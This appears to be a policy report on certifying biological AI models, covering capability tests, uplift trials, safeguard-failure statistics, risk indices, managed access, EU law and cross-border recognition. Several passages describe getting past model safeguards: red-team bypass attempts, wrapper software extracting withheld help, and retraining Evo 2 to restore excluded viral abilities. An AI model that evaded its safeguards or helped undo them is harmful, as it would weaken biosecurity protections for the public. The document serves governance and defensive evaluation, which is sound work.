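Testing can show that an AI system has a dangerous ability much more convincingly than it can show that the system lacks one. One specialist getting serious help from a model shows that the ability is there, while a hundred who get none may have asked the wrong questions. A certificate for a biological AI system would therefore have to state the exact claim being certified, how testers checked it and which version of the system they used.

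### Three claims a certificate could make

Suppose the developer of Marlow's chatbot wants it certified for use in biology. A certifier could certify that the chatbot lacks a dangerous ability, that its safeguards work, or that the developer follows a sound process for testing and releasing models.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | How it could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The system lacks a dangerous ability | Tests with the safeguards switched off, by skilled people trying hard to get useful answers | Better questions or extra software bring out an ability that the testers missed |
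| The safeguards work | Many varied attempts to get around them, plus harmless requests to see what they block by mistake | Someone invents a new way around them |
| The developer follows a sound process | Records of tests, decisions and incidents, and interviews with staff | A careful developer misjudges a model |

One of the first two claims can hold without the other, even for a single model. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) describes one language model that the company released in two forms. Fable 5.1 is for general use and has additional safeguards that stop it from doing certain high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the underlying ability should give the same result for both forms, but a certificate for Fable's safeguards would not apply to Mythos.

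A certifier would find no safeguards to test in most biological design tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a survey of 375 such tools, only 3% of which had any safeguards.

The claim about process resembles the management-system certificates that laboratories can obtain. An auditor could ask whether the developer had ever delayed a release because of a bad test result, and who could overrule the testers. This certificate would be more likely than the others to remain valid after a model update, but it would reveal the least about what the chatbot can do.

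### Questions, experts and written plans

The cheapest way to test an AI system's ability is to give it questions with known answers. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the hardest sets of such questions, covers specialised laboratory problems. Chan and colleagues report that the leading model answered 43.8% correctly, while virologists answered 22.1% correctly in their own areas of expertise.

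This is a striking result, but in the questions an expert has already noticed that something went wrong and described it in the right terms. A beginner at the bench might not realise there was a problem. A high score therefore shows that the model has useful knowledge, but not that a beginner could obtain it and use it.

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as someone trying to misuse the system. They can follow up a vague answer, spot a subtle mistake and change their approach, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. They judge how much the model would help with its safeguards off, then try to get past the safeguards when they are on. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, lists red-teaming by experts and by CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, alongside virology tasks and trials with human participants.

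The weakness of red-teaming is that its results depend on the experts who do it. Two virologists may disagree about whether an answer would save a specialist a week or a year. "No serious help found" also means much less after two days than after two months, so a certificate should state how long the experts had and what they knew.

Uplift trials measure how much better people do with a model than without it. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial by Anthropic in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute compared seven developers and listed no such trial for the other six, although OpenAI had run an earlier study with 100 participants.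 According to Chan and colleagues, that study found at most a mild improvement from GPT-4, too small to distinguish from chance.

A written plan can score well and still fail. In a virology trial of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, summarised in *Section 2*, average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68. But even the lower count of critical failures, 4.3 compared with 6.6, would leave plenty for someone to get wrong.

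### A randomised trial at the bench

Few researchers have tested whether AI helps people do physical laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to language models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone.

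Participants could work in a BSL-2 laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They received safety training and a four-hour lesson in using language models, but no protocols or instruction on the equipment. They had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. The virus was a modified one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The main outcome measure was success in all three middle tasks, which together resemble the route from a known genetic sequence to a virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

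Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without language models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw in the internet group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

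Other measurements suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The language-model group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the language-model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

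The researchers then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models multiply success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The range also includes 1, which would mean no benefit.

The participants' records suggest why the models did not help more. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner was unlikely to notice. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40% of the group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Someone learning what healthy cells look like probably gains more from a video than from text.

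A certifier could not use this trial to declare any model safe, even the ones it tested. The trial could have missed a real difference, especially because so few people finished. The researchers also supplied the laboratory and the materials, and participants did the tasks separately instead of carrying one project from start to finish. These choices limit what the trial shows about a real attempt, in which a beginner would also have to set up a laboratory.

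The participants also used models that are now old, mostly systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, with GPT-5 becoming available partway through. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that look for dangerous requests and answers, so the trial did not test safeguards. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

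### Why newer findings are more worrying

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside review by MCNAIR, the lower one (CB-1) concerns significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds in making, obtaining and using known weapons. The higher one (CB-2) concerns new weapons, and for it Anthropic asks whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work.

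In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" in the assessment text reproduced in *Claude Fable 5*. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups. By September it was also treating Mythos 5.1 as a CB-1 model, so its new assessment focused on CB-2.

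Anthropic thinks its models can significantly help people make known weapons, while Hong and colleagues found that AI gave no clear benefit to beginners doing harmless tasks. Both can be right, because they assessed different models and people in different ways. Hong and colleagues counted the laboratory work finished by beginners who had models from a year earlier. Anthropic made an overall judgement about newer models, based on automated tests, written tasks and experts' opinions, and considered people who already have some technical training.

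The burden of proof also differs. Hong and colleagues looked for a difference too large to attribute to chance, whereas a developer that "treats" a model as having reached a threshold can add safeguards before anyone has demonstrated the danger in a laboratory. A model could easily warrant those safeguards and still make no detectable difference in a trial of 153 beginners.

Computer-only tests also show larger effects than work at the bench. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 study of eight sets of biosecurity tasks, in which beginners with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. In another set of tests, every AI agent (a model that can plan and use software tools) beat the typical human expert at tasks such as designing DNA fragments and writing instructions for laboratory robots.

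Chan and colleagues caution against comparing these studies directly. They want evaluators to measure finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and to report results for each kind of user. A certifier should do the same, because a single score would hide the difference between a model that helps a student write a plan and one that helps a trained virologist rescue a failed experiment. Chan and colleagues also cite an argument, from a later analysis, that researchers have overstated how much a lack of hands-on skill limits beginners. If that is right, certifiers should worry more about progress on computer tasks than the Boston trial suggests.

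Outsiders have played only a limited part in these judgements. MCNAIR asks Anthropic to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more tests with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test MCNAIR knew of dated from May. A developer that chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results has even more control than the factories in Gujarat that chose their own auditors.

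Anthropic's method is also moving away from the yes-or-no verdict that a certificate needs. According to *Section 2*, since February 2026 Anthropic has put less emphasis on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on the overall risk. That is a sensible way for a company to make its own decisions, but an auditor would find it harder to say that a decision was wrong.

Some researchers who don't work for the developers are less alarmed. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (August 2026), a RAND report's lead author says that AI has not yet crossed the most dangerous thresholds. The report still recommends nine ways to reduce the risk.

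### Ranking the biological design tools

A language model's answers are easy for an expert to read and judge. A biological design tool may return a string of letters or a predicted shape, and evaluators may need an experiment to find out whether the output works. They should not make a dangerous organism just to see whether a tool can design one. They can test the tool on harmless stand-ins or compare its predictions with existing measurements, but then they have to judge how well the result applies to dangerous organisms.

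Testers also have to decide which abilities matter. Chan and colleagues distinguish a series of achievements: predicting a protein's structure, designing a working protein, writing a whole genome and producing an organism with hazardous properties. A tool that succeeds at one may fail at the next. No published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, with an experiment confirming that the pathogen works.

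The broadest attempt to rank these tools is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, sets out the method. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, such as protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They found 890 tools in the scientific literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches, for a total of 1,131. (Chan and colleagues give 1,107.)

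From these, the researchers shortlisted 367 tools that might be at the frontier, then chose 57 for detailed assessment to cover a variety of tasks, designs and risky capabilities. They rated each tool's potential for misuse, maturity and availability, and combined the ratings into one score.

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Action recommended ("Red") | 13 | 23% |
| Consider action ("Amber") | 15 | 26% |
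| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The 23% applies to 57 advanced tools that the researchers selected, so it can't be generalized to all biological AI. It also reflects concern about 13 of those tools, and nobody showed that they had helped anyone do harm.

The findings on access are more troubling. Eight of the 13 tools in the highest category (61.5%) were fully open source. Chan and colleagues add that the Index found no correlation between how risky a tool's capabilities were and how easy it was to get, so developers evidently weren't controlling the riskier tools more tightly.

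The Index was designed to find tools that need closer examination, and Zakaria recommends urgent testing and red-teaming of the priority ones. A certifier could likewise use it to decide where to start. Marlow could not use it to check its own protein program, because the Index does not name the tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. They think this was deliberate, since a public list of the riskiest tools could help people who would misuse them find them. A public list of certified tools would raise the same problem as a public list of certified DNA suppliers.

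Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a fixed ranking soon goes out of date. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes a successor that will use automated searches to find new tools and help experts decide which to assess first. It will publish summaries and share the details with trusted governments.

RAND is also developing a risk calculator. Developers will enter a model's characteristics and their release plans, and receive a risk estimate and suggested safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, which is right, because the result will only be the developer's self-declaration.

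### What fifty clean tests show

Suppose testers make 50 independent attempts to get past the safeguards on Marlow's chatbot, and the safeguards hold every time. If the safeguards fail with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that they hold all 50 times is (1 − *p*)^50, which falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/50), or about 5.8%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%.

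The real rate may be far lower, but 50 tests cannot show that. The upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of clean tests, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean tests, and 0.1% takes about 3,000.

If each attempt had an independent 6% chance of working, someone who made 12 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. A developer could reduce this risk by suspending accounts after several suspicious requests, so testers should examine how the developer responds to repeated attempts as well as how often individual attempts succeed.

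The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what the certificate covers. Fifty rewordings of one question are closer to one test than to 50. If all 50 were in English, the result would be weak evidence about how the chatbot handles requests in Portuguese. A person trying to misuse the chatbot would look for the kinds of request that the testers had left out, and repeating the old kinds of test would not reveal them, however many were added.

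As with DNA screening software, testers also need harmless requests, because a chatbot that refused every question about bacteria would pass all 50 tests. The certificate should report both how often the safeguards fail and how often they block harmless requests, so that readers can see whether a developer has improved one rate by worsening the other.

### When a certificate goes out of date

Anthropic published assessments of new models in February, May, June, July and September 2026, so a certificate with the usual three-year term would soon apply to a model that few people still used.

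Testing every release from scratch would be slow and expensive. A certifier could do less if a new model were no more capable than one it had already tested. Anthropic made this kind of comparison in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), where it judged that Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5. A biological certificate needs a narrower comparison, because a model could be weaker at coding and better at virology. The certifier should therefore repeat the biological tests and skip the rest.

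A developer can change a model's safeguards without changing the model itself. If too many scientists complain about refusals, for example, it may loosen a classifier overnight. A certificate of the model's abilities would still be valid, but a certificate of its safeguards could become worthless. Developers should have to report such changes, and the certifier should be able to repeat a sample of its tests at any time without warning.

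Adding tools to an AI system can change what it does, even if the model stays the same. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI agents and found that they could choose biological tools and perform the first steps of using them. This could reduce the expertise a person needs, although the researchers call for more tests of whether agents can complete a design. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that combining agents with biological tools creates risks that neither has alone. Chan and colleagues also describe a test in which extra software around a model obtained help that the model would otherwise have withheld.

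Further training can undo a safeguard built into a model. The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with DNA sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers then trained it on data from 110 such viruses. Chan and colleagues report that the altered model gained a modest ability to predict which variants of one virus would evade immunity. A certificate issued for the original Evo 2 could have been accurate but would not have applied to the altered copy, a problem that matters most for open-weight models.

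An accurate certificate would therefore name the model version, the safeguards, the connected tools and the kinds of test, and it would lapse if the version, safeguards or tools changed in a way that could affect the result. The developer can report its own changes but may not know about those that users make. If Marlow's staff connected the certified chatbot to their protein program, they would be using a combination that nobody had tested, while the developer's website would still show the same certificate.

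## Who could approve biological AI systems across borders?

No authority can approve a biological AI system on behalf of other countries, and hardly anyone has proposed creating one. Only one of the main proposals comes close to international licensing. The others would check users, restrict data or give governments early access for testing. The European Union has the strongest legal powers over AI developers, but those powers probably don't cover most specialised biological models. The most realistic arrangement is for national authorities to decide for themselves and accept one another's test reports.

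### One plan for licensing and several weaker ones

*Position*, a paper for the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, proposes the plan closest to licensing. An international registry would classify AI models by risk, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable biological design tools. The precedent is export control, under which governments restrict sales of goods with both civilian and military uses. The paper also proposes an "International Bioscience Response Reserve" to ensure fair access during health emergencies.

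The paper's main concern is hostile states, which could get around safeguards designed to stop terrorists. But a registry seems least likely to stop a state, because a government that wanted a weapon could train its own tool in secret. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) points out that these tools need less computing power than language models and that their developers often release them openly. A registry would do more to stop people who depend on someone else's tool.

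Masisi and colleagues list the demanding regional option of treating AI used for biological design as "high-risk" under the EU AI Act. Developers would have to assess risks before deployment, document their training data and keep logs. Sensitive applications would also need independent oversight.

At a London meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety in April 2026, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Stuart Russell signed a statement that asked for less than cross-border approval. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces the statement. It calls for public authorities to get early access to systems that might give dangerous biological help, and for tiers of oversight modelled on biosafety levels. It also says that, until broader defences mature, only validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, should have the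 most dangerous capabilities and datasets.

The biological part of the statement does not mention a certificate or a power to block a release. The part on cyberattacks calls for thresholds that trigger testing and delayed release, "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". The signatories consider cyberattacks the more urgent danger, which may explain the difference. But one of their reasons for delay, that nobody can take back an open-weight model, applies equally to biology.

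### Checking the user instead of the model

Chan and colleagues explain that biological models have no representation of a user's intent and cannot refuse a request as a chatbot can, so most of the protection has to come from controls around the model. The simplest control is to decide who may use the model.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for NTI, sets out how developers could control who uses their models. It distinguishes between giving someone the full model (its code, training data and weights) and letting them send requests to a copy that the developer or a platform hosts. A host can watch for unusual requests and keep the safeguards in place, so the framework allows more people to use a hosted tool than to download it.

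| Risk level | Example | Who could have the full model | Who could use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts whether two proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 | A broad model trained on many organisms but not validated by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 | Designs variants of a gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason | Identifiable, legitimate users |
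| 4 | Trained on dangerous pathogens' genomes and validated with new experiments on variants | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason |

Suppose Marlow's virology group wants the full version of a level 3 tool. The developer would confirm that the scientists work at Marlow, check an identity document or hold a video call, and look for publications or other links to science. For a level 4 tool, it would also examine the project's funding or oversight documents and might call a colleague who knew about the work. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that DNA suppliers often do more for high-risk orders, such as requiring a biosafety officer's signature. The lighter checks are defensible because the tool delivers information rather than physical material.

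The framework is voluntary guidance for developers, funders and platforms. It draws on six case studies, interviews with 15 other people and a workshop. Nobody has yet measured how many malicious users its checks would stop or how many honest ones they would turn away.

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a three-tier system of user checks, based on the customer checks that banks make to prevent money laundering. It argues that filtering requests or outputs suits biology poorly because nobody can reliably predict what a new sequence will do. That is a good reason to check users, but a user with excellent credentials could still misuse the tool or lose control of the account.

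Managed access would give a certifier something more definite to examine than the model. An auditor could apply for access under several invented identities, much as testers place trial orders with DNA suppliers, and see which ones the platform accepted. The certifier could then attest that the platform checks its users properly, but not that its tools are safe.

### What European law reaches

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. The law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, which includes trying to make it misbehave. The provider must also reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A voluntary code of practice adds detail and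 lists chemical and biological risks among those providers should assess.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also order the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission does not approve models, however. A provider has to notify it that a model meets the threshold, but doesn't need permission to release the model and receives no certificate afterwards.

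A specialised biological model probably falls outside these duties, even if it is large. The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026, *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*). The criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidelines are more than 10<sup>23</sup> training operations and the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video.

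Evo 2 is a DNA model whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from about 9.3 trillion DNA letters. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six, a common rule of thumb for estimating training compute, gives about 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is 22 times the lower figure but less than a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold. The model also produces DNA sequences instead of ordinary language. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research.

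The Commission could therefore end up supervising Marlow's chatbot but not the protein program connected to it. Wang and colleagues criticise computing power and model size as poor proxies for harm. This is clear in biology, where a small model trained on dangerous data may be more worrying than a large one trained without it.

Wang and colleagues also argue that narrow models are easier to evaluate, because they have a defined task, a limited range of inputs and reproducible results. A certifier could measure fairly precisely how well Marlow's protein program predicts shapes. But the dangerous use may be a different task from the intended one, so the certifier would still need a biologist to suggest what else to test.

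### American audits and an ISO certificate

In the United States, Illinois will require independent audits of frontier AI developers from 2028. California's approach includes a registry of AI auditors. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee.

None of these certifies that a model is biologically safe. The Illinois audits examine the developer, so a good result would mainly be evidence that the developer follows a sound process. A registry lists auditors and can exclude unqualified ones if its entry requirements are strict enough, but it doesn't assess models. The accord isn't legally binding, and a company that broke it would risk only its reputation and its relations with the government.

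An audit firm that knows corporate governance well may be able to confirm that a developer held a safety meeting before a release, but not whether the virology tests discussed there were any good. Illinois or California could make its system more useful for biology by requiring at least one qualified biologist on any audit that covers biological risk. But frontier-model rules were probably not written for a small university group that publishes a design tool.

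A company can already be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI and the counterpart of ISO 35001, published in 2023. An auditor checks whether the organisation has an AI policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on the public, manages its data and suppliers, and corrects its failings. The standard applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that develop it, so Marlow could be certified too.

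ISO/IEC 42001 does not specify biological tests or set a pass mark for them. A developer could identify biological misuse as a risk, commission a weak test, record the result and still meet the requirement. A certificate for a company's cloud service also might not cover the research team that publishes its open-weight models. Because accreditation bodies already have ways to recognise management-system certificates from abroad, this certificate is easier to use across borders than any other evidence about AI, but it is among the least informative about biology.

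### After an open-weight release

A national authority that approves an open-weight model cannot control copies that people later retrain, for example on data from dangerous viruses. A licence that forbids misuse helps little, because the developer may never find out who has a copy. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, describe open-weight models as having "no undo button". They also found no common standard for deciding when a developer should release weights openly, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They recommend making openness depend on demonstrated safety.

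Governments have three main ways to intervene before copies spread.

| Approach | What it could prevent | What would get past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Publication of a model that fails its tests | Retrained copies, and models from countries without the rule | Testing fees and delay |
| Controlled hosting | Unsupervised use and removal of safeguards | Stolen weights or accounts, and rebuilt tools | Servers, user checks and less outside scrutiny |
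| Restricted data | Training or retraining on new hazardous data | Data already public, and models that do well without it | Secure computing and slower research |

Approval before release is the least intrusive option for users, who can do as they like with a model once it passes. But the decision is effectively permanent, and testing is better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. The authority should test the model both as submitted and after someone has tried to retrain it. It could also approve hosted access first and consider approving release of the weights six months later, after seeing how people used the model.

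Requiring approval for every model would waste most of the effort, because many biological tools pose little risk. A university group with one programmer could not manage a long assessment of a program that sorts enzymes. An authority could ask all developers for a short declaration and examine only tools with worrying features. Carter and Butchello suggest three such features: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and predictions that work across many organisms.

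### The price of controlled hosting

A developer that hosts its model can fix it or switch it off for everyone at once if testers find a problem. Some companies already give users different levels of access, for commercial and other reasons. For example, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online, but gives the weights only to users with an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

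Other scientists need to inspect a model to find its mistakes, and most journals and many funders expect authors to share their data and tools. A host could let peer reviewers examine the weights on its own computers, but independent researchers would still need the developer's permission. They might also have to send the host unpublished sequences, which companies and competing laboratories would be reluctant to do.

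For researchers in poorer countries, a hosted model could be better or worse than a downloadable one. A scientist in Kampala who can download the weights may have no computer powerful enough to run them, while a hosted version needs only a browser and a decent connection. Carter and Butchello therefore see hosted tools as a way to widen access. But they also report that tests of "legitimacy" often favour established, well-funded institutions, and that some interviewees wanted criteria flexible enough for newer organisations. One wanted a person, not just software, to judge applications.

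A laboratory that depends on a foreign host could also lose access during an outbreak if sanctions, prices or company policy changed. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought foreign scientists might avoid a platform run by the US government. One said scientists might hesitate to identify themselves because their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. A platform with hosts in several regions, free accounts and a right of appeal would cost more, but researchers would have more reason to trust it.

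Hosting also works only while the tool is hard to replace. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general AI agents may increasingly be able to reproduce part of a restricted tool from published papers, test data and open-source software. These agents might also help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out. A host should review its restrictions whenever a similar open tool appears, because checking users of the hosted tool would then inconvenience scientists without protecting anyone.

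### Restricting the most hazardous data

The third approach starts before anyone trains a model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. These do not correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

- Level 0 covers nearly all biological data and has no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers the sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi.
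- Level 2 covers data on properties such as host range in viruses that could cause pandemics in animals.
- Level 3 covers data on properties such as transmissibility and immune evasion in viruses likely to infect people.
- Level 4 covers data on changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains.

Suppose Marlow's virology group measures which animal cells its virus can enter. If the virus belongs to a family that could cause an animal pandemic, the results would probably be level 2. Marlow would classify the data before collecting them, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Other scientists could then use the data after proving their identity and logging in with a hardware key. For data at levels 3 and 4, they would send their code to a secure computing environment, which would release only checked results and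 block the export of raw weights from any model trained on highly hazardous data. All Marlow's tuberculosis data would be level 0, because the four restricted levels cover only viruses.

In the American version, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, and scientists could appeal its decisions. The rules would also cover privately funded research, and the public would help pay for the secure computers. Data on a pathogen causing a major outbreak would be exempt. These are sensible protections, though a small laboratory would still have to wait for decisions it now makes itself.

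Some evidence suggests that the missing data matter. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data for the protein model ESM3 noticeably weakened its performance on virus-related tests, and Evo 2 did poorly at predicting the effects of changes in human viruses. But some of Bloomfield's co-authors partly reversed the Evo 2 exclusion by retraining the model on viral sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only newly created data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public. Their plan therefore does little about abilities that models can learn from existing sequences.

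Bloomfield and colleagues assume that AI models will need new measurements of what viruses do, such as how well a variant escapes antibodies, to gain the most dangerous abilities. They acknowledge that some models already predict how well viruses will thrive from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise their proposed levels of data restriction if this approach worked broadly. If their assumption holds, restricting data could make open release safer, because someone with a copy of a model's weights would lack the data to retrain it. The benefit would disappear if another country published equivalent data, so they want all nations with significant biological research to adopt similar rules.

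The best combination is probably open release for most tools, controlled hosting for the few that raise serious concern, and restrictions on a narrow range of new data. Approval before release would be most useful for deciding which tools need controlled hosting.

### Accepting another country's tests

A developer could face a separate biological assessment in every country where it has users. Mutual recognition would let one authority rely on another's tests, as countries already do with medical laboratories, and still decide for itself whether to allow a release.

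The most obvious starting point is the international network of national AI institutes, which began in November 2024. Its founding members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members have tested models together and compared their methods, which helps prepare them to recognise one another's results. The network has no power to approve models, and joining does not commit a country to accepting other members' findings.

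The United Nations has broader membership and even less regulatory power. In 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise evidence about AI, and a global dialogue where governments discuss how to govern it. The panel could report which biological tests predict real abilities, and the dialogue could let countries without an AI institute comment on a draft standard. Neither body is set up to test individual models, and some of the necessary evidence would be too sensitive for a public UN report.

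Agreement on test methods is the most promising route because it doesn't require a new treaty or agency. Recognition would also mean little without it, because two institutes could report very different results for the same model without either making a mistake. Suppose a model solves a difficult design task on 20% of its attempts. An institute that allows one attempt would expect a score of 20%. Another that allows ten independent attempts and counts any success would expect about 89%, because the chance of ten failures is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%.

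A small group of institutes could agree on how many attempts each test allows, which tools are available, how much expert time is used and whether the safeguards are on. They could all test the same reference model without seeing one another's results, then investigate any large differences. Once their results were close enough, each could accept the others' reports for a named version of a model. The institutes should begin with harmless stand-in tasks, which they can share more freely.

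### Secrecy, rivalry and unequal capacity

Institutes have to keep their best test questions secret, as testers of DNA-screening software do, and some of the questions would also help someone trying to make a weapon. Partners would therefore have to exchange their results and a description of the method, and perhaps let a visiting specialist see the questions on site, which takes more trust than recognising a filter test.

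Developers also keep secrets. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* reports that outside evaluators' access varies by developer and that companies often set the scope of the tests. A commentary in TIME adds that governments lack companies' technical knowledge and their data on suspicious users. Companies know what their models can do, but governments may have information about what an attacker still needs. Recognition would work better if the authority could require access, choose the tests and tell foreign partners when a developer had refused a request.

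Rivalry between the United States and China could prevent them from recognizing each other's approvals even if the technical work succeeded. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource* urges the US government to stop China from obtaining bulk and sensitive American biological data. A shared system for restricting hazardous data would be hard to separate from that competition, since each side might suspect the other of using safety as an excuse to keep useful data for itself.

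Some cooperation is still possible. The *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, from the Chinese arms-control association CACDA and its American partner NTI, supports coordinated, practical measures to reduce emerging biological risks. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute, has published an argument that managing open-source biological models is in both countries' interests. Both documents are non-governmental, so they commit neither government. As a first official step, the two countries could agree on a list of abilities that each would test models for at home, without exchanging models or test questions.

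Most countries have no team that could perform the tests. The London statement calls on "leading AI jurisdictions" to develop their own capacity, which would leave other countries relying on their judgement. Even large countries may struggle to find one suitable authority. Digital Watch's *Advancing Scientific AI with Safety Ethics and Responsibility* (2026) describes a panel in India where participants argued that the country's research system is too varied for central oversight and that biosafety officers and information-security staff should share the work.

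Masisi and colleagues found that the African national AI strategies they examined cover AI mainly as digital technology, with little on biological design. They also report that the African Union development agency's AI roadmap for 2025–2030 includes a continental certification standard but no biosecurity guidelines for screening sequences. Adding biological requirements to that standard would be cheaper than creating another body. African specialists could join the test teams of established institutes, then form a regional group that reviews foreign reports and repeats some of the tests. These specialists should also help choose the tests, because a group that only reviews finished reports could do little to correct tests that leave out local languages, diseases or laboratory conditions.
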